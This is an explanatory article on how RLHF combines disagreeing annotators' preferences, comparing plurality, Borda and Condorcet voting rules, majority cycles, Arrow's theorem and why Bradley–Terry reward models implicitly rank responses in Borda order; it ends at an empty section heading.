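# Voting rules for combining annotator preferences in AI training: plurality, Borda, Condorcet methods and majority cycles

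## How the same annotators can produce three different winners

A voting rule turns many people's rankings of a set of options into one collective ranking or one winner. Social choice theory, the field that studies voting rules, developed around elections and committees. In the past few years, researchers have applied it to training AI language models, because the companies that build these models face a similar problem. They pay people to judge a model's answers, and those people disagree, but training requires a single standard of what a good answer is.

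Annotators compare or rank responses, which are candidate answers to a prompt (the text a user types in). In voting terms, the annotators are the voters and the responses are the candidates. Training code rarely has a step named "voting", but some step has to settle the annotators' disagreements, and different methods can select different responses from identical judgments. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* calls the choice of method itself a value judgment.

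### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual method of training on annotator preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a model of them, then optimise the language model against that fitted model. By 2026, RLHF is one of several training stages. Developers also train on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and use RLHF for qualities no program can check, such as tone and subtler things people like or dislike in an answer.

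An annotator typically sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one, which may still be incorrect. Many interfaces offer a graded scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the grades to a simple choice between A and B before training.

Some developers collect rankings instead. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the model that preceded ChatGPT. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine responses yielded 36 comparisons.

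From these comparisons developers fit a reward model, a function that gives each response a single score. Fitting it requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are two responses, and $y \succ y'$ means that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$. The score of response $y$ is $r(x,y)$. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred, while a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73 percent chance and a lead of three points gives it 95 percent. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

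Training the reward model means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice developers minimise this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the reward model's adjustable parameters, $D$ the dataset of comparisons, $y_c$ the response the annotator chose, $y_r$ the response the annotator rejected, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the dataset. The loss on a comparison is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below.

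This formula doesn't identify the annotator. If twelve people prefer one response and seven prefer the other, the loss is the same as if one person had answered nineteen times and chosen the first response in twelve of them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a truth they all share. That is reasonable when disagreement comes from haste or misreading. But when people want different things from the model, fitting the reward model amounts to combining their preferences, even if no one intended it to.

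In the last step the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model towards higher scores:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The language model being trained is $\pi$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is its probability of producing response $y$ to prompt $x$. The starting model is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the new model's responses. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a language model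 trained to maximize its scores without any constraint ends up producing responses that score well because of the reward model's errors.

If the language model could take any distribution at all, the objective would have an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\big(r_\theta(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose the starting model produces two responses equally often and one of them scores 0.1 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$ the trained model produces the higher-scoring response 2.7 times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.02$ the ratio is about 148 to 1. A hair's breadth between two scores can therefore decide almost everything a user sees. (Notation varies: Halpern and colleagues write $1/\beta$ where Lambert writes $\beta$, so a large $\beta$ in their survey means a weak penalty.)

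A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model. Rearranging the exact solution gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss uses only differences between scores, so the constant cancels, and developers can put this expression into the loss and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

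### The voting rules

The classical rules are easiest to state if every annotator ranks every response.

Plurality ranks responses by how many annotators put them first and ignores the rest of each ranking.

A response's Borda score is the total number of head-to-head votes it wins against the other responses. With three responses, each annotator gives two votes to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. Dividing the score by the number of votes the response could have won gives its average chance of being preferred to another candidate response.

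Other rules use the results of head-to-head contests between responses. The majority margin in a contest is the number of votes for one response minus the number for the other. A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response head-to-head. There may be none, because majority preferences can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A Condorcet method is any rule that always selects the Condorcet winner when there is one. The simplest uses the Copeland score, which is the number of head-to-head contests a response wins, regardless of the margins.

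Ranked pairs, a Condorcet method due to Nicolaus Tideman, uses the size of each majority. It accepts majority verdicts from strongest to weakest and skips any that would close a cycle. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an election with 23 voters in which C beats A 15–8, B beats C 13–10 and A beats B 12–11. Ranked pairs accepts C over A, then B over C. Accepting A over B would close a cycle, so the method skips it, and the final order is B, C, A. Two other rules each produce a different winner from the same ballots. Borda's order is C, B, A, and instant runoff, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and recounts, puts A on top.

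The argument over these rules began in eighteenth-century France. Jean-Charles de Borda attacked plurality in *Mémoire sur les Élections au Scrutin*, a nine-page paper in the Academy of Sciences' volume for 1781, which was published in 1784. He had already presented the idea in 1770, according to the Academy's notice. As the mathematician Janet Heine Barnett explains in *The French Connection*, he wanted to refute the common belief that the most first-place votes always show what the electorate wants. The Marquis de Condorcet published his much longer *Essai* in 1785, with voting theory as a small part of it. Both works then received little attention until the twentieth century, when, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the field grew rapidly with the work of Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black.

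Borda's example, which Barnett reproduces, has 21 voters. Eight put A first, seven put B first and six put C first, so A wins under plurality, although the other thirteen voters all put A last. But C has the highest Borda score and also beats both rivals head to head. The example counts against plurality, but Borda and Condorcet methods both choose C, so a closer contest is needed to show how those two differ.

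### Nineteen annotators and a question about medicine

Suppose a user asks a language model whether to stop taking a prescribed medicine, and the developer has three responses to compare. Response A is a direct answer, response B is a balanced answer with caveats, and response C refers the user to a doctor. Nineteen annotators rank them as follows.

| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
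| 3 | A (direct) | B (balanced) | C (referral) |
| 4 | A (direct) | C (referral) | B (balanced) |
| 2 | B (balanced) | A (direct) | C (referral) |
| 4 | B (balanced) | C (referral) | A (direct) |
| 6 | C (referral) | B (balanced) | A (direct) |

The first choices are 7 for A, 6 for B and 6 for C, so plurality selects the direct answer.

In head-to-head contests, B beats A 12–7, with votes from the two BAC, four BCA and six CBA annotators. C beats A 10–9, with votes from the BCA and CBA groups, and beats B 10–9, with votes from the ACB and CBA groups. C is the Condorcet winner because it wins both of its contests.

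Each response's Borda score is the sum of its votes in its two pairwise comparisons, which is 12 + 9 = 21 for B, 10 + 10 = 20 for C and 7 + 9 = 16 for A. Annotators therefore prefer B in about 55 percent of its comparisons, C in 53 percent and A in 42 percent.

| Rule | A | B | C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first choices) | 7 | 6 | 6 | A |
| Borda score | 16 | 21 | 20 | B |
| Copeland score | 0 | 1 | 2 | C |
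| Ranked pairs (final position) | 3rd | 2nd | 1st | C |

The direct answer wins under plurality, even though it loses both of its head-to-head contests and ten of the nineteen annotators rank it last. It wins only because the twelve annotators with a different first choice split evenly, six for caveats and six for referral.

More annotators prefer C, the referral, to B, the balanced answer, than the reverse. B still has the higher Borda score because twelve annotators prefer it to A, the direct answer, while only ten prefer C to A. Without A, every rule in the table would select C, since they all reduce to a simple majority when there are only two responses. A defender of Borda would say that the extra votes against A are evidence of how widely acceptable B is, while a defender of Condorcet would say that a response most people reject should not affect the choice between the other two. The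 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* discusses an election with the same kind of choice and finds good arguments for both candidates.

The Bradley–Terry model cannot exactly reproduce these nineteen annotators' preferences. To match B's 12–7 win over A, B's score must exceed A's by $\ln(12/7)$, about 0.54. To match C's 10–9 win over B, C's score must exceed B's by $\ln(10/9)$, about 0.11. C would then lead A by about 0.64, which implies that 66 percent of annotators prefer C to A, but only 53 percent do. The fitted scores are therefore approximate, and they follow the Borda order if every pair appears equally often in the data. The user with the medicine would then most likely get caveats because of a default statistical method.

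### How annotation differs from an election

Developers are unlikely to have ballots this tidy. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) compare social choice with RLHF on four points: what the options are, who supplies preferences and in what form, what the process must produce, and how people judge the result.

An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a prompt has a practically unlimited number of possible responses. Annotators see only a few of them, usually generated by a recent version of the model in training. The options they compare therefore depend partly on chance, and two samples from the same model are often near-duplicates. Conitzer and colleagues show how duplicates can change the winner with the example of a group choosing a restaurant. Fifty-two percent prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Indian one. Then somebody lists the Chinese restaurant's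 two floors as separate options, the 52 percent split evenly between them, and the Indian restaurant wins under plurality with 48 percent.

Annotators' ballots also contain less information than voters' ballots. A voter in an election can rank every candidate, but an annotator sees only a small fraction of the prompts, most ballots are a single comparison, and two annotators may never judge the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues employed about 40 contractors and, to save money, had only one of them label most comparisons. On the medicine question, this procedure would record one of the nineteen rankings, with a 7/19 probability that it puts the direct answer first. The other eighteen opinions would enter, if at all, through similar prompts that other contractors judged. Most of the combining therefore happens across prompts, inside the reward model's parameters, so nobody can recount the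 votes.

Conitzer and colleagues propose making that step explicit. A jury, rather than a single annotator, would rank the responses to each prompt, and a stated voting rule would combine the rankings before anyone fits a reward model. Alternatively, they suggest training a model to predict individual annotators' ratings from their characteristics, simulating a representative sample of the population, and combining the predictions. Using a jury multiplies the cost of every label. Simulation avoids that cost, but its results depend on how accurately the model predicts the ratings of people who were never asked.

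RLHF also differs from an election in its output. An election produces a winner or a short list of winners, while RLHF must produce a function that scores any response to any prompt, including ones no annotator has read, on behalf of users who were never consulted. Evidence on how well preferences carry over to new people is limited but not discouraging. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for the groups they were trained on. However, all the annotators had come through the same hiring process, and most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, so the small drop is weak evidence of how well the models would predict other people's preferences.

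Because the output is a set of scores and not a winner, the standard tests of voting rules need rewording before they apply, and Dai and Fleisig try to do this for several of them. Their version of the Condorcet requirement supposes that each annotator has a numerical reward for each response. One response must score higher than another when its average reward across the population is higher by more than some threshold. This can give a different result from a majority vote. If two annotators prefer C to B by one point each and a third prefers B to C by three points, the majority favours C while the average favours B. Much of the dispute between voting rules is about whether to count how many annotators prefer a response or measure how strongly they prefer it.

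Incentives may differ as well. Voters sometimes misreport their preferences to get a better result, and Conitzer and colleagues show how an annotator could do the same with ratings. An annotator who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10, and expects two others to give it 6, can report 0 and lower the average from 5 to 4. Dai and Fleisig consider such manipulation a less pressing concern in RLHF because the number of possible responses is huge. They are probably right for the usual data, since annotators who only choose between two responses cannot exaggerate.

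Developers judge a reward model largely by its accuracy, meaning how often it predicts the choice of an annotator whose labels were not used to train it. Accuracy is a poor guide to which voting rule a model reflects. The nineteen annotators' rankings contain 57 comparisons. A reward model that orders the responses C, B, A matches 32 of them, and one that orders them B, C, A matches 31. The two models would lead to different advice for the user about the medicine, but their accuracy differs by less than two percentage points.

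## Why majorities can form a cycle

The nineteen annotators disagreed about the medicine question but still had a Condorcet winner. A group may have none even when every member ranks the responses sensibly. Suppose eleven annotators rank three responses to another prompt.

| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B 8–3, with votes from the ABC and CAB groups. B beats C 8–3, with votes from the ABC and BCA groups. But C beats A 6–5, with votes from the two smaller groups, BCA and CAB. So whichever response the developer picks, most annotators prefer another one.

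The cycle is possible because the eight people who prefer A to B are not the same eight who prefer B to C. Only the five ABC annotators hold both views, and five out of eleven is not a majority. An annotator with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three majority preferences in a cycle, so the three majorities cannot average more than two thirds of the vote. These eleven annotators reach that limit, with 22 of the 33 pairwise votes.

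| Rule | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first choices) | 5 | 3 | 3 | A, then B and C tied |
| Borda score | 13 | 11 | 9 | A, B, C |
| Copeland score | 1 | 1 | 1 | three-way tie |
| Ranked pairs (final position) | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | A, B, C |

A's Borda score is its 8 votes against B plus its 5 against C. The responses tie on Copeland score, since each wins one contest and loses one. Ranked pairs first accepts the two 8–3 results, then drops the 6–5 result because it would complete the cycle. Plurality, Borda and ranked pairs all select A, although six of the eleven annotators prefer C to A.

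### Where cycles in the data come from

Annotators with different priorities can produce the eleven rankings in the example. Suppose A is the most accurate response, followed by B and C. B is the shortest, followed by C and A, and C is the friendliest, followed by A and B. If five annotators rank the responses by accuracy, three by brevity and three by friendliness, the result is the example's eleven rankings. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, worry about such cycles when people compare AI agents, because the usual scoring models assume that group preferences never cycle. Collecting more votes from the same population will not remove such a cycle.

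A single annotator can also produce a cycle. Someone who cares about accuracy, tone and brevity might prefer whichever response is better on two of the three. This person could prefer A to B for accuracy and tone, B to C for accuracy and brevity, and C to A for brevity and tone. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, mention this possibility and warn against treating every cycle as error. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, cite experiments from 1969 to 2021 that report such choices, along with critics who question how common they are. An individual annotator's cycle can appear in the data if they judge pairs separately, but not if they must rank all the responses at once, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT.

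Sampling noise can also produce a cycle. Suppose a developer collects one vote per pair on the medicine question, each from a randomly chosen member of the nineteen. The full group's majorities contain no cycle, but the three collected votes form one 25 percent of the time. With 101 votes per pair, drawn independently from a large population with the same mix of rankings, the sampled majorities still form a cycle about 21 percent of the time, because two of the three contests are almost even.

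More votes on the close pairs would eventually remove a cycle that comes from noise. Asking the same annotators about all three pairs would show whether individuals contradict themselves. Neither check is possible if each prompt has one annotator who supplies a full ranking, because one ranking cannot contain a cycle. Such a dataset will show no cycles within any prompt, even if majority preferences in the population often form them.

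### Which majorities a reward function can represent

A reward model's scores cannot run in a circle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, turn this observation into an exact condition. They require only that a reward function $r$ put the majority's choice higher in every pair:

$$P(y \succ y') > \tfrac{1}{2} \;\Longrightarrow\; r(y) > r(y')$$

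They prove that, if no pair is tied, such a function exists exactly when the majorities contain no Condorcet cycle. The scores are deliberately not required to predict the size of each majority, so the theorem covers every reward function, not only those that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

If a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and another prefers C to A, no function $r$ can score each winner above the option it beats. It would need $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$, which no numbers satisfy. The same is true of longer cycles.

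For the other direction, assume there is no cycle and build the scores as follows.

1. Some response wins all its contests. Suppose instead that every response loses at least one. Start with any response, move to one that beats it, then to one that beats that, and so on. The number of responses is finite, so this walk must return to a response it has already visited, and the loop is a cycle. That contradicts the assumption, so some response never loses, and without ties it beats all the others.
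2. Give that response the highest score and set it aside. The remaining responses contain no cycle either, so one of them beats all the rest. Give it the next-highest score, set it aside, and continue until none remain.
3. Now take any two responses. The one set aside earlier beat everything still in the pool, including the other one, and it has the higher score. The scores therefore agree with every majority.

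Again assuming no ties, checking groups of three is enough to detect any cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If D also beats B, then B, C and D form a cycle. If B beats D, then A, B and D form one. Liu and colleagues use the same argument to reduce a cycle of any length to a cycle of three.

The theorem is about whether a suitable reward function exists, not whether training finds it. The nineteen annotators' majorities contain no cycle, so scores of 2 for C, 1 for B and 0 for A match every majority preference. The standard fitting method can still put B first, so a fitted reward model can disagree with the majority even when there is no cycle.

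A cycle doesn't make a reward model useless either. Scores that put A above B above C agree with two of the three majorities among the eleven annotators and reverse only the majority for C over A, which was decided by one vote. The larger worry is that a developer who looks only at the scores will see an ordinary ranking with modest gaps and no sign of the cycle. If every pair appears equally often, the fitted Bradley–Terry model predicts that 56 percent of annotators prefer A to B, when 73 percent do. It also predicts that 62 percent prefer A to C, when only 45 percent do.

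### How likely a cycle is

Three responses can be ranked in six ways, so a population can be described by the share of people who hold each ranking. Liu and colleagues sampled populations, treating every possible set of shares as equally likely, and found a cycle in about 6 percent of them, which they consider "not small". But these populations are hypothetical, and nothing suggests that real ones are spread evenly over the possibilities.

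The classical calculations instead assume impartial culture, meaning that each voter independently picks a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. With three voters and three options, the first voter can have any ranking. For a cycle, the second voter must have one of the two rankings that keep the same circular order but start with a different option, which has probability 2/6. The third voter must have the remaining ranking with that circular order, which has probability 1/6. The probability of a cycle is therefore 2/6 × 1/6 = 1/18, or about 5.6 percent.

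Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, collects the known values. Restated as the chance that no Condorcet winner exists, some of them are:

| Voters | 3 options | 5 options | 7 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 16.0% | 23.9% |
| 11 | 8.0% | 22.9% | 33.8% |
| Very many | 8.8% | 25.1% | 36.9% |

With more than three options, some cycle is more likely than these figures indicate, since the other options can form a cycle even when there is a Condorcet winner. With three options, two of the eight possible outcomes of the pairwise contests are cycles, so coin flips would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The three-option figures are lower, which Harrison-Trainor attributes to voters' own consistency, since a voter who ranks A above B is more likely than not to rank A above C as well.

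With a fixed number of voters, a Condorcet winner becomes less likely as the number of options grows. Sauermann (2022) worked out how quickly this probability falls for any odd number of voters in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*. For three voters and a large number of options $n$, the probability is close to $2.78/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 28 percent for a hundred options and 9 percent for a thousand.

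Liu and colleagues prove the matching result for cycles. With at least three annotators and random rankings,

$$P(\text{some Condorcet cycle}) \;\ge\; 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. The idea is to divide the responses into separate groups of three. With three annotators, each group has an independent 1/18 chance of forming a cycle, so the chance that none does is $(17/18)^{n/3}$ when $n$ is a multiple of three. With 30 responses, a cycle is at least 44 percent likely. With 300, it is at least 99.7 percent likely. These are underestimates, because the argument ignores every cycle that crosses between groups.

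Liu and colleagues extend the result to responses of unequal quality using what they call the Luce model. Each response $i$ has a weight $\lambda_i$, and an annotator builds a ranking from the top by drawing responses one at a time with probability proportional to weight. If the weights stay between fixed positive bounds, cycles still become almost certain as the number of responses grows, though the constants now depend on the bounds and on the number of annotators. They conclude that models trained with RLHF "will fail to effectively represent human preferences".

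The theorem gives good reason to expect cycles in the recorded votes of a small panel, but not in the preferences of the wider public. Under the Luce model, the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers response $i$ to response $j$ is $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$. This is the Bradley–Terry model with scores $\ln \lambda_i$. If the weights all differ, the population as a whole has no cycles and a reward function represents its preferences perfectly. Cycles appear only because a limited panel is an imperfect sample of that population and, with enough responses, some will be nearly equal in quality.

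Random rankings are likely to overstate cycles for a related reason. In an impartial culture no response is better than another, so every contest is close to a tie and is decided by chance. Some agreement among annotators makes cycles less likely. Suppose each annotator has an even chance of holding one shared ranking and otherwise ranks at random. With three annotators and three responses, the probability of a cycle falls from 1/18 to 1/36. With very many annotators it falls to practically zero, because on each pair about three quarters of them agree with the shared ranking. Sauermann makes the same point about friends choosing a holiday rental, who usually manage to agree on one because some rentals are simply better.

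Cycles can be more common than they are with random rankings. If every voter picks one of the three rankings in the 11-annotator example with equal probability, three voters produce a cycle 22 percent of the time. Sauermann proves that this kind of population, in which voters share a circular order but start at different points, makes a Condorcet winner as unlikely as possible. This result disproves an earlier claim that random rankings set the upper limit on the paradox. Random rankings overstate how often cycles occur only if real annotators agree more than chance would predict, which has to be measured.

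Annotators can disagree about which response is best without creating a cycle. In 1948 Duncan Black showed that cycles cannot occur if the options lie along a single scale, such as blunt to cautious, and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite point in either direction. With three options, nobody then ranks the middle one last. In the 11-annotator example, every response is ranked last by somebody, so the rankings do not fit any such scale.

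### Splitting preferences into a ranking and a cycle

Asking only whether a cycle exists treats a 6–5 majority like an 11–0 majority. Jiang and colleagues measure how much of the data a ranking can explain. Write $m_{ij}$ for the majority margin of response $i$ over response $j$. Their method looks for scores whose differences $s_i - s_j$ come as close as possible to the margins, in the sense of the smallest total squared error. When annotators compare every pair of $n$ responses equally often, the solution is each response's average margin, counting a margin of zero against itself:

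$$s_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j m_{ij}$$

The differences between these scores are the ranking part of the data, and the rest is the cyclic part. In the 11-annotator example, A has margins of +5 against B and −1 against C, so its score is 4/3. B's margins cancel, so its score is 0, and C's score is −4/3.

| Contest | Margin | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 5 | 4/3 | 11/3 |
| B over C | 5 | 4/3 | 11/3 |
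| C over A | 1 | −8/3 | 11/3 |

The cyclic part is the same in all three contests. Adding the margins around the loop (5 + 5 + 1 = 11) and dividing by three also gives its size, 3⅔. The sum would be zero if a ranking explained the margins completely. The cyclic part and the part explained by a ranking are orthogonal, so their squares add up. The squared margins total 51, and the cyclic part contributes 40⅓ of that, or 79 percent. Jiang and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the unexplained part with any ranking, to show how far the ranking can be trusted.

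Jiang and colleagues show that, when the data are complete, the scores in the ranking part put the responses in the same order as Borda. The cyclic part cancels out of every Borda score because each response in a pure cycle gains from one contest exactly what it loses in another. Majority verdicts, however, depend on both parts.

This explains why Borda and Condorcet methods disagree about the nineteen annotators. Their margins are 5 for B over A, 1 for C over A and 1 for C over B, which give scores of 4/3 for B, 2/3 for C and −2 for A. The ranking part therefore puts B ahead of C by 2/3, but the cyclic part puts C ahead of B by 5/3, so C wins their head-to-head contest by one vote. There is no Condorcet cycle here, but the cyclic part accounts for about 31 percent of the squared margins, enough to reverse the order of the top two responses.

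Singh and Davidov use an equivalent version by the mathematician Donald Saari and stress this difference between having a cyclic part and having a cycle. When three scores are evenly spaced, as in the 11-annotator example, the majorities cycle only if the cyclic part is more than twice the gap between neighbouring scores. The example meets this condition because its cyclic part, 11/3, is more than twice the gap of 4/3.

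With more responses, the cyclic part can also show where the conflict lies. Jiang and colleagues imagine diners whose majority preferences form one cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, although nearly everyone prefers the luxuries to the fast food. A ranking of all six foods would reliably place the luxuries above the fast food, but the order within each group would be unreliable. Similarly, a reward model fitted to such data could separate good responses from bad ones without providing a sound basis for choosing among the best.

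If annotators have compared every pair and the margins add up to zero around every group of three, the preferences have no cyclic part. If some pairs haven't been compared, a loop of six responses can be inconsistent even when every fully compared group of three is consistent. Jiang and colleagues measure these longer loops separately. Because annotation data has many gaps, checking only groups of three may miss part of the conflict.

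### Why a better rule cannot remove the problem

McGarvey proved in 1953 that any pattern of pairwise majority results, including any cycle, can arise from a group of voters who each have a consistent ranking. His construction adds two voters for each pair of options. If A should beat B, one voter ranks A first, B second and the remaining options in any order. The other ranks those remaining options in reverse order, followed by A and then B. Both voters prefer A to B and they cancel each other out on every other pair, so repeating the step for each pair builds the whole pattern.

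This takes $n(n-1)$ voters for $n$ options, or six for a cycle of three. *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026) credits Stearns with lowering the number to $n+2$ in 1959. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*, study what very small panels can produce. Three voters can generate every pattern of majorities on up to seven options, but not every pattern on eight. Five voters can generate every pattern on up to twelve options, but not every pattern on 22. InstructGPT's contractors ranked at most nine responses per prompt, so a panel of five annotators could in principle have produced any pattern of majorities.

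A developer might hope to find a rule that avoids cycles and is otherwise as fair as majority voting. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, published in 1951, rules this out for methods that use only rankings. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, state it with five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible set of individual rankings.
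- Unanimity: if everyone prefers A to B, the result does too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the result for A and B depends only on how individuals compare A and B.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no individual whose strict preferences always prevail.
- Transitivity: the result is a consistent ranking, without cycles.

With at least three options and two voters, no rule satisfies all five conditions. Deciding each pair by majority vote satisfies every condition except transitivity. Livson and Prokopenko prove that any other rule that meets the first four conditions also violates transitivity, producing a cycle for some set of rankings. They show that the cycle can include every option, so that no option ranks first.

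Independence is the main cause of majority cycles because it requires the rule to decide each pair of options separately. The result does not take into account how a voter's preferences on different pairs fit together, which is what makes an individual's ranking consistent.

The standard proof of Arrow's theorem uses the same three rankings as the 11-annotator example. A group is decisive if the result always follows its members when they agree about a pair. By unanimity, all the voters together are decisive. Suppose some members of a decisive group of two or more rank ABC and the others rank BCA, while everyone outside the group ranks CAB. The whole group prefers B to C, so the result puts B above C. To be consistent, the result must then put either A above C, which only the ABC voters want, or B above A, which only the BCA voters want. Either way, part of the group has overruled everybody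 else. Arrow's other conditions imply that voters who can do this on one pair are decisive on all pairs. Repeating the argument shrinks the decisive group to one person, who is a dictator.

Majority voting avoids a dictator because the group that can decide a comparison stops shrinking before it reaches a single annotator. The five ABC annotators and the three BCA annotators together form a majority of eight out of eleven that puts B above C, but neither group can overrule the rest alone. The other six annotators outvote the ABC group and put C above A, and the other eight outvote the BCA group and put A above B, which completes the cycle.

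Every method in use must violate at least one of the conditions. When a single contractor ranks the responses to a prompt, that contractor is a dictator for that prompt in Arrow's sense. Methods that randomise over a cycle do not produce a single ranking. Borda and ranked pairs do produce one, except when there are ties, but they violate independence. Both rank A above C for the eleven annotators, but if the developer deletes B, both rank C above A, even though no annotator has changed their mind about either response.

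## The case for Borda: average support across all comparisons

The standard way of fitting a reward model is to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the resulting scores rank the responses in Borda order. Developers who use this method therefore adopt Borda by default, and few ever decide which of Arrow's conditions to give up.

### Why reward models follow Borda

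Take a single prompt, and suppose the developer builds each comparison by drawing two responses independently from the same distribution, with $q(z)$ the chance of drawing response $z$. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$, and set it to one half when $y$ and $z$ are the same response. The Borda score of $y$ is its average chance of winning:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \sum_z q(z)\, P(y \succ z)$$

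The theorem mainly assumes that the developer has unlimited comparisons, and so knows every share $P(y \succ z)$ exactly, and that the reward model can give each response any score without affecting the others. If the loss then has a minimum, the scores $r$ at that minimum satisfy $r(y) > r(y')$ exactly when $\text{Borda}(y) > \text{Borda}(y')$.

The proof is short. With unlimited comparisons, the loss for this prompt is

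$$L(r) = -\sum_{y,z} q(y)\,q(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

and its derivative with respect to the score $r(y)$ is

$$q(y)\sum_z q(z)\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\Big].$$

At a minimum this derivative is zero for every response, which gives

$$\sum_z q(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \text{Borda}(y).$$

The left side is the average chance of winning that the reward model predicts for $y$, and the right side is the actual average. Let $f(t) = \sum_z q(z)\,\sigma(t - r(z))$. The last equation becomes $\text{Borda}(y) = f(r(y))$, with the same function $f$ for every response. Since $\sigma$ is increasing, $f$ is too, so a response with a higher score always has a higher Borda score.

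When every pair is equally common, the fitted scores for the nineteen annotators on the medicine question are about 0.14 for B (the balanced answer), 0.07 for C (the referral) and −0.21 for A (the direct answer), so the reward order is B, C, A.

| Contest | Annotators who agree | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| C over A | 52.6% | 57.0% |
| C over B | 52.6% | 48.2% |

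Every prediction is wrong by about 4.4 percentage points, but the errors cancel for each response. B's predicted support is too low against A and too high against C by the same amount, so its average is correct. However, the reward model predicts that a majority prefers B to C, when a majority actually prefers C. With $\beta = 0.02$, a starting model that produced B and C equally often would end up producing B more than thirty times as often as C. DPO minimises the same loss, so in the ideal case it also raises B's probability by the largest factor.

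The loss doesn't always have a minimum. If every annotator prefers one response to all the others, the loss keeps falling as that response's score rises. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that adding a small penalty on large scores ensures a minimum exists and preserves the Borda order, provided every pair is equally common.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation between predicted and actual averages to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published a method for rating chess players in 1929. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently, as did Ford, but they all assumed that the Bradley–Terry model correctly described the preferences. Anderson and colleagues stated the theorem in close to its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues brought it to RLHF. The modern version holds even when the Bradley–Terry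 model is false, so it covers the nineteen annotators, whose preferences the model cannot reproduce.

The theorem identifies the rule implicit in the loss function, but real training doesn't fully meet either condition, since most pairs get one vote and all responses share the reward model's parameters. The Borda score also depends on the distribution $q$, so the order can change with the choice of responses to compare.

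### What Borda rewards

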